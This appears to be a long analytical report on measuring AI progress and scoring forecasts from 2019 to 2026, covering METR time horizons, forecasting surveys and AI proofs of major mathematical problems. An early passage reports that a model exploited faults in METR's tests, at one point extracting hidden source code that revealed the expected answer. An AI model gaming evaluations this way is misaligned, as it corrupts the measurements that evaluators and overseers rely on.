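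Combining tests of different difficulty largely solves this, as long as some of them are still hard for the best models. METR is running out of such tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR could only place its time horizon between 5 and 66 hours. The low end would make it no better than GPT-5.2, while the high end would be a huge jump. METR can add longer tasks, but it then has to find out how long people take to do them.

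Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty in these measurements. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

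### Release dates and unreleased models

Laboratories improve their systems continuously but release them only occasionally. If a laboratory gains one point a month and releases a model every six months, its public scores rise in steps of six points. A laboratory that releases more often may appear to be speeding up when it is only showing its progress sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* can show further steps because METR sometimes skips models it lacks the capacity to test.

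Epoch AI deals with this by drawing a straight line between successive records and comparing daily values, which doesn't change its main conclusions. Including models that a laboratory has built but not released would be better still, as METR was able to do for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

Before that, Anthropic's progress looked like a jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from an estimate of how far Claude Mythos Preview advanced on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The post warns that the model may just have been unusually large, in which case progress could slow again, and that Anthropic may have optimized for its internal tests. As hugobowne notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on such tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

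Once unreleased internal models are included, the results no longer fit a single step up at Mythos with no other change of pace, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public models alone could be read that way. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that the company had made about two years of progress, at the historical rate, in one year.

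Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 14 points a year. From then until Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 23 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the second period is extended to Fable 5.1, which scored 164 by September, the rate falls to roughly 18 points a year, only about 1.3 times as fast as in the first period. Part of the gain was catching up, since Opus 4.5 was three points behind the best model at the time. This is how one company could speed up so much while the overall record stayed on its trend.

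METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, the feedback loop that could lead to a sharp takeoff has begun, though people still direct the work. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't yet test the explanation.

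## How forecasts of AI benchmarks turned out, 2019 to 2026

A trend line can show that AI sped up, but not whether anyone expected it to. Since 2019 several groups have collected forecasts of AI's benchmark scores and compared them with the results. Forecasters have usually guessed too low on benchmarks, but most of them correctly expected little change in jobs and economic growth by now.

### Early scorecards

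In 2022 Miles Brundage of OpenAI listed tasks that people had once thought very difficult for AI but on which it had recently made great progress. The Metaculus essay on AI milestones reviews what the site's forecasters had expected in each field. It counts programming and the video game StarCraft as clear surprises and image generation as a partial one. It finds no surprise in protein folding, poker or interpreting pronouns.

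The verdict on the StarCraft forecast is based on dates. When the program AlphaStar beat a professional player in January 2019, the crowd thought this was still six months away. Before the contest began, it had thought this was 18 months away. In poker, forecasters ended near 50% on whether an AI would beat several opponents at once by a deadline. The breakthrough came two years after the deadline, but neither outcome would have been very surprising given a forecast of 50%.

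For image generation there was no result to check, so the essay instead examines whether the forecast date had moved closer for a related event, a Japanese comics magazine crediting an AI as an author. This shows that forecasters changed their minds, but not that they were wrong. Even the StarCraft verdict is subjective, because nobody had set a threshold for surprise beforehand. A six-month miss was ordinary if the crowd's range of dates covered three years.

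In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a tournament from Metaculus that suited the purpose better. Forecasters gave a full range of possible answers to each question and could win prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

When the answer is a number, the log score compares a forecast with one that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range the question allows, which scores zero. The Metaculus Prediction averaged 0.70 in the tournament, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site. If these are natural logarithms, the crowd typically put about twice as much probability near the right answer as the even spread did in the tournament, and almost nine times as much on the site as a whole. About 30% of the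 tournament forecasts did no better than the even spread.

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of AI papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts taken together were neither too high nor too low. Prieto doubts that the non-benchmark questions measured AI's importance very well, which makes the results weak evidence that AI does better on tests than in the world. Some of those questions were about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

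Forecasts that were too high were often far too high. Results fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If a crowd is well calibrated, results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a separate experiment with benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that scores on one benchmark, a set of competition problems called MATH, ended up in the far upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated the results the most, while forecasts by the Metaculus crowd and by Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated.

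### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the same two kinds of forecaster on a wider range of subjects. In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

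Four of them concerned what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on the outcome, presumably meaning a result at least as good as the one AI achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
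| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts. The Olympiad question was about the year in which an AI would win gold. The superforecasters put almost 98% of their probability on dates later than the actual one, and the experts put more than 91% on later dates. The experts' 8.6% probability of gold by the actual date was close to Christiano's forecast in his bet with Yudkowsky, while the superforecasters thought gold much less likely than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did.

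The last column gives the Bayes factor in favour of the experts for each outcome. Their product is about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the four outcomes were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the correct combined factor may not be much above the 3.7 from the Olympiad alone.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, which is another reason not to make too much of their lead on AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the total was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which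 made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules are hard to beat.

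### The AI 2025 survey

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, collected 421 responses to a survey of one-year forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most respondents came from the site's newsletter and its followers on X, and they were not typical of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

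| Benchmark | What it tests | Score shown to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

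The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. On 20 December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

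This is a small example of a jump in a benchmark score causing a jump in forecasts, and the forecasts were slightly too high. Epoch AI's analyst also overshot, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The o3 result may have misled people because OpenAI ran the test itself. When Epoch AI tested o3, the model's best score was 18.7%.

The Cybench miss was also partly due to a starting figure that was too low. The organizers told respondents that the record was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected the odds of solving a task to triple over the year. Starting from 45%, that would have given a forecast of 71%, removing almost half of the 20-point error. Some respondents had also expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

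OSWorld is harder to judge because its tasks kept changing. A July update altered most of them, and about a tenth depend on live websites. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the original seven tasks, and newer, untested models might have scored higher. The SWE-bench Verified score ended seven points below the median forecast. Respondents had argued, reasonably, that companies were training hard for the benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve.

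Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, the share of ranges that contained the answer varied from 70% to 87% and averaged 81%. This is very good calibration, but fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

The forecasters did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure was again out of date, at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Correcting it would have raised the forecast to about $22 billion, which still leaves most of the error. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which even this unusually bullish group hadn't expected.

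By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three waves. The 339 experts include leading AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

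The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only about 23% of the experts thought a score of 90% by then was more likely than not. According to Todd, who joined the panel that August, the score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI therefore passed the experts' 2030 forecast more than three years early.

The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

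Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on FrontierMath too, but in August 2025 forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. More than seven months earlier, respondents to the AI 2025 survey had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, which turned out to be about right. The early part of the rise was therefore predictable, since this group of mostly junior AI professionals foresaw it even though the panel of eminent experts did not.

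Experts were still cautious in the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

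In the same wave, the median expert predicted that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach eight hours in late 2027 if it tripled every year, as METR's main measure did before 2024, or in January 2027 if it grew at the recent rate of tenfold a year. The expert median implies growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. Experts may have doubted that METR could find enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon, but if not, they were forecasting a severe slowdown.

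### How far the panel changed its mind

The institute repeated one question from the first wave, about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a scale that puts credit cards, a "technology of the decade", at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
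| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which closed much of the gap between the two groups. Most individuals moved very little. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level.

The panel also didn't forecast that AGI was imminent. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they eventually agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they would do so by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel hadn't answered this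 question before, so nobody can tell whether its forecast had changed.

All these answers came before most of the rise on FrontierMath that Todd reports for 2026, or at least before the September figure. A later wave might show a larger revision.

An earlier LEAP question shows how a survey's wording can distort its results. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of panelists would later say that each one matched events best. Experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. This confuses a share of panelists with a probability. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate", the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice would be zero.

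The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects that the slow scenario was already ambitious. That scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, while an optimistic Wall Street analyst thought a general household robot was about ten years away. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no scenario to choose.

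### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd's October 2026 review also compares groups of forecasters. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

That method scores the leaders generously, because it counts a forecast as fairly good even if the event takes three times as long as predicted. A panelist who gives a number for a fixed date gets no such allowance. The leaders may still have been the closest, but this comparison isn't strict enough to show it.

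Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario *AI 2027* described, though many readers thought it extreme. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

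Three of Todd's own formal forecasts were within the ranges given, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd may have overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

Other reviews of past predictions reach the opposite conclusion. *2025 in AI predictions*, for example, finds that most public predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. The two results are compatible because they come from different groups. The post acknowledges that people who publish a striking prediction about the next year are likely to be those who expect the most. Members of a panel have to answer even if they expect nothing striking. Each review is therefore accurate about its own sample, but neither shows how people in general have done.

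### Do the errors form a pattern?

Eleven of the benchmark forecasts described above can be compared directly with a result: four from the 2022 tournament, five from the AI 2025 survey and two from LEAP. Ten of the results were higher than the forecasters expected, though only just on RE-Bench and on FrontierMath in 2025. If each result were equally likely to be above or below its forecast, independently of the others, at least ten of the eleven would be above 0.6% of the time.

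But the errors were far from independent, because a few strong models set most of the records and the faster trend since 2024 raised many scores at once. If we count each exercise once and add the 2019 tournament, we have four that leaned too low, which would happen by chance one time in 16. This is still some evidence that forecasters guess too low on benchmarks, but far weaker evidence than the long list of misses suggests.

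The choice of questions also affects the result. Organizers tend to pick benchmarks that are new, prominent and very hard for current models, and companies then want to do well on those benchmarks. A record that starts at 2% can't fall, so any large surprise must be upward. A good forecaster would allow for all this, but someone who considers only how hard the problems are would guess too low.

Reviewing forecasts before their deadlines adds another bias. AI has already beaten the LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030, so we know in 2026 that it was too low. The same experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and if that is too high, we won't know until 2030. An early review will therefore find too many underestimates, even if the forecasts are unbiased.

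### Straight lines and curved trends

Todd blames some of the errors on linear thinking. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so on a steadily rising curve it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but forecasters can easily treat it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

The record score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% over the 13 months to the end of 2025, or about three points a month. At that rate, it would reach 67% in September 2026. If the odds of solving a problem instead kept growing by the same factor each month, it would reach 89%. The actual score was 94%, so most of the apparent acceleration comes from assuming a straight-line trend.

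This explanation has limits. The respondents who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise along the steep part of the curve guessed too high, and forecasters don't always extrapolate in a straight line. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains a forecast that driverless cars will provide 2.2% of ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Doubling the share at the end of 2024, 0.27%, every year gives almost exactly those numbers.

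Mayland's method also shows why a careful forecaster may be slow to expect a leap. Mayland starts with the fine print and the past rate of change, then looks for obstacles such as regulation and manufacturing capacity. These obstacles matter a great deal for cars but hardly apply to a benchmark, which a company can master without regulatory approval or a new factory. Superforecasters made their reputations on geopolitical questions, where the status quo usually persists, and the habit of expecting little change may explain some of their errors on AI.

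### Where forecasters expected too much

The best-known overestimate of AI progress concerns the video game Montezuma's Revenge. By the 2022 Metaculus essay, the crowd's original date for an AI to learn the game had passed two and a half years earlier, and its newer forecast on a related question was still two and a half years away. The best program had come close to exploring every room, but it needed 1.2 billion frames of play, 24 times as many as the question allowed.

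Scores beat forecasts where companies direct their effort, and may lag behind them elsewhere. The overestimate is consistent with this pattern, because laboratories have little reason to work on the game.

AI may also improve more slowly at tasks that a computer can't mark. *Hurtling through 2026* scores a set of predictions for that year. AI systems easily met the prediction about solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several got perfect marks. They had not yet produced, from a one-paragraph request, a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an acclaimed human-made game. This is one person's demanding standard, but AI systems could not meet it through any amount of training against an answer key.

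Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. This was the easier prediction, since "no change" is usually right over a year or two. The lack of a large effect is also consistent with the revenue surprises, because $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of world output.

Forecasts of jobs in 2030 will be a harder test. The median LEAP expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. A quarter of the experts expect the number to fall by more than 4%. Murphy and colleagues found no general expectation of heavy job losses in blue-collar or service work.

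### What a missed forecast says about AGI

The LEAP panel's forecast for FrontierMath was far off, and much of the error seems to have come from misreading a smooth trend rather than from a jump in capabilities. Over the same period, the record score on Epoch AI's broader capabilities index stayed close to its trend line.

The benchmark results also don't clearly favour the people who expect AGI soon. In the AI 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass workers at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those with later dates, though Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick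 Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is a modest reason to prefer their figure, but these results don't show that skill at one-year questions carries over to forecasts of AGI.

When AI reaches a benchmark earlier than forecast, the expected date of AGI should move forward only if that ability was holding AGI back, or if the error shows that AI is progressing faster in general. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI requires expert mathematics, expected in 2030, the ability to run long projects, expected in 2034, and a robot with human dexterity, expected in 2035. If AI masters the mathematics in 2026, the expected date of AGI is still 2035. That date changes only if the forecaster decides that the same error affected the other two forecasts.

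Benchmark forecasts have also been too low so often that another low one is only weak evidence of a sharp jump toward AGI. Suppose somebody gives a 20% chance to such a jump in the next few years. They think the next benchmark forecast has a 95% chance of proving too low if a jump is coming. Given the record so far, they might put that chance at 80% even without a jump. The Bayes factor is then about 1.2, so another forecast that proves too low should raise their estimate only from 20% to 23%.

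A result that is unlikely if progress is gradual would be much stronger evidence of a jump. For example, AI might suddenly improve within a few months at robotics, long research projects and good fiction, which companies can't easily train for with automatic marking. If the same person had thought this 50% likely with a jump and 5% likely without one, seeing it should raise their probability of a jump from 20% to 71%.

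## The mathematics results of late 2026 as a test of surprise

Between September and November 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that most forecasters had expected to stay open for years or decades. Many of those forecasters had recorded dates or probabilities beforehand, so we can work out how surprised they should have been. It is harder to tell whether their forecasts of AGI also jumped.

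### What AI proved

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's 166-page solution shows that such a flow doesn't always stay smooth, at least when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, estimates that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for the solution. The work built on an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a rival proof, and Buckmaster's account of their role differs substantially from OpenAI's.

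On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more solutions at once. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The result is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

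The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which help mathematicians estimate how common prime numbers are. Some of the zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others have a real part of 1/2. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved this with Claude, using a model that Anthropic had not released.

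Alpöge's timeline of the work starts with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends less than six weeks later. In a letter quoted by thezvi, Alpöge says he steered the search toward combining two ideas that had already worked together in a simplified setting, and that Claude then got far ahead of him. The proof builds on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov that settles a version of the hypothesis in a different number system. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to it. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum of length X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

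Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz comparing Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Alpöge admits that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which also reports that his work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages.

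What he published instead was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean proof can still mislead if it proves a slightly different statement from the intended one, so mathematicians had to check both. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
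- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The communities certified the proof a day after its release, before any mathematician had understood all of it.

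### What forecasters had expected

In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this rank. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. AI solved one 21 months after the survey, about 28 years earlier than that estimate.

Calculating surprisal requires the probability that the researchers gave to a solution by September 2026, which a median date doesn't provide. If they spread the first half of their probability evenly over the 29 years to 2054, they gave about 3% to a solution by then, for a surprisal of 5 bits. But the median could also be 2054 if a fifth of the researchers expected a solution within five years and many others expected to wait a century.

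Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027, so the surprisal was 3.8 bits. For a solution by September 2026, 15 months before the deadline, it was higher, at 4.8 bits if half of Todd's 7% was on later dates. Todd explains that FrontierMath scores rose faster than expected, and that the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights had seemed likely to be larger. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress correctly, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

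Yudkowsky remarked after the announcement that forecasters had still put the resolution of the Riemann hypothesis at 2035 one week earlier. Häggström traces this date to Metaculus question 6494, on when somebody will resolve the hypothesis. According to thezvi, the forecast had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Thezvi thinks the crowd really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026, because many people don't update their forecasts.

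If the July median was 2045 and forecasters spread their probability evenly up to the median both times, the chance of a resolution by the end of 2030 rose from about 12% to 24% between July and mid-November. The odds only slightly more than doubled, although AI had solved one Millennium problem and hundreds of lesser ones. Experts were also slow to change their views. In mid-October, after OpenAI's mass release, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050.

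Forecasts on other Metaculus questions imply very different levels of surprise. In January 2025, the forecast for *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* was 58%, which makes the Navier–Stokes solution hardly surprising. In November 2025, 61 people forecast the date of the next solution. Their median was September 2031, and they gave only a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. The first group's odds of a solution before 2028 were therefore more than four times the second's.

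| Forecaster | Forecast | Error or surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this rank: about 2054 | 28 years |
| Todd | The same, by December 2027: 7% | 3.8 bits |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | Anyone solves another Millennium problem before 2028: 58% | 0.8 bits |
| Metaculus, November 2025 (21 people) | Riemann solved: December 2059 | 33 years |
| Metaculus question 6494, mid-November 2026 | Riemann resolved: 2035 | about 9 years |
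| Superforecasters | Another Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026: 10% | 3.3 bits |

The last row comes from Understanding AI, which cites interviews by the Forecasting Research Institute.

The surprise was mostly about timing. On Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, forecasters gave a 92% chance that any proof by 2100 would confirm the hypothesis, so the answer itself carried about 0.1 bits of surprise. AI's role was not very surprising either. Metaculus forecasters on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave this a 38% chance in November 2025, or 1.4 bits.

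Traders on a small play-money market had also become more confident by spring. On Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, the price for a solution before 2027 rose from 13% in December 2025 to 29% in April 2026, a 2.7-fold increase in the odds. AI had not by then solved any of the year's most famous problems.

AI forecasters did no better than people. Thezvi describes a forecast in which Claude gave the proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window, for a surprisal of 11 bits, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus crowd's median of 2035 implies about 0.6% for a window of that length, which was too high by Claude's standard. Claude's biggest mistake was to ignore that somebody was asking, which was a hint that a proof might already exist.

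In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. Taking even odds only makes sense for someone who thinks the chance is at least 50%, which was far above almost everyone else's estimate. In July 2026 an X user called Myk predicted that the hypothesis would be proved on 21 November, one day after it actually was. Myk also predicted in the same post that the proof would fit in a tweet and that Gödel would fall in February, so the post was closer to a joke than a forecast. With so many people posting dates, one of them was likely to come close.

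### Was Riemann easier than people thought?

Some of the forecasting error may have come from misjudging how hard the problem was, rather than what AI could do. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, an incomplete proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, became public. Masullo had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI and used a completely different approach. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the proof credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says the draft is not fit for submission.

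If Masullo's approach works, people may have been close to a proof without AI, so even a forecaster perfectly informed about AI could have guessed too late a date for Riemann. Masullo had shown the work to other mathematicians months earlier, so the shared announcement date needs no special explanation. An unexpectedly easy problem is a less plausible excuse for the survey of AI researchers, because Navier–Stokes and hundreds of other problems were solved within weeks of each other, and they can't all have been unusually easy by chance.

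Some forecast questions may stay open for years despite the proofs. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires a proof to be published in a prestigious journal. In February 2026 its traders gave a 20% chance to a proof by people and AI together, 3% to AI alone and 75% to no proof. Alpöge released code instead of a conventional paper, so the question could still resolve to "no proof" under the publication requirement.

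Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, requires a journal to publish a solution by an AI working independently, and Alpöge's guidance probably rules out the Riemann proof. The forecast also shows how noisy small crowds are. In December 2024 the median date was January 2037, with ten forecasters. By January it had moved up to December 2033, with 14 forecasters, and by August it had moved back to August 2035, with 18. The odds of a solution before 2030 doubled and then fell most of the way back, which may only reflect who joined.

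### Did forecasts of AGI jump too?

The clearest jump was in forecasts of further mathematical results. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. According to a post that thezvi quotes, the price on real-money prediction markets for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week, around the time of the Riemann announcement. The odds rose at least 19-fold, while the tripling rule requires only a threefold rise. Thezvi calls this an overreaction but thinks the old price was too low.

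There is no evidence of a similar jump for AGI. Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 to 65%, which less than doubled the odds. If the whole change was a response to November's results, he judged them less than twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2028 as in one where it doesn't. Inc. Russia connects the revision to the results only by timing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, revised his forecast in October, before the Riemann proof. He now expects AGI within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he had suggested around 2030 in May and five to ten years the previous December. It attributes part of the change to AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026)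 notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier dates, so the size of the revision is uncertain. He gave no probabilities from which to calculate odds.

No forecasts from November or December 2026 are available for Metaculus' AGI questions. The last known forecast for the first general AI system dates from before the end of October, so it can't show how the crowd reacted to Riemann. Tripling the odds would raise the chance of such a system by the end of 2030 from about 51% to 76%. The forecast may have risen that much, but it may also have barely changed, because the question also requires a robot to build a model car.

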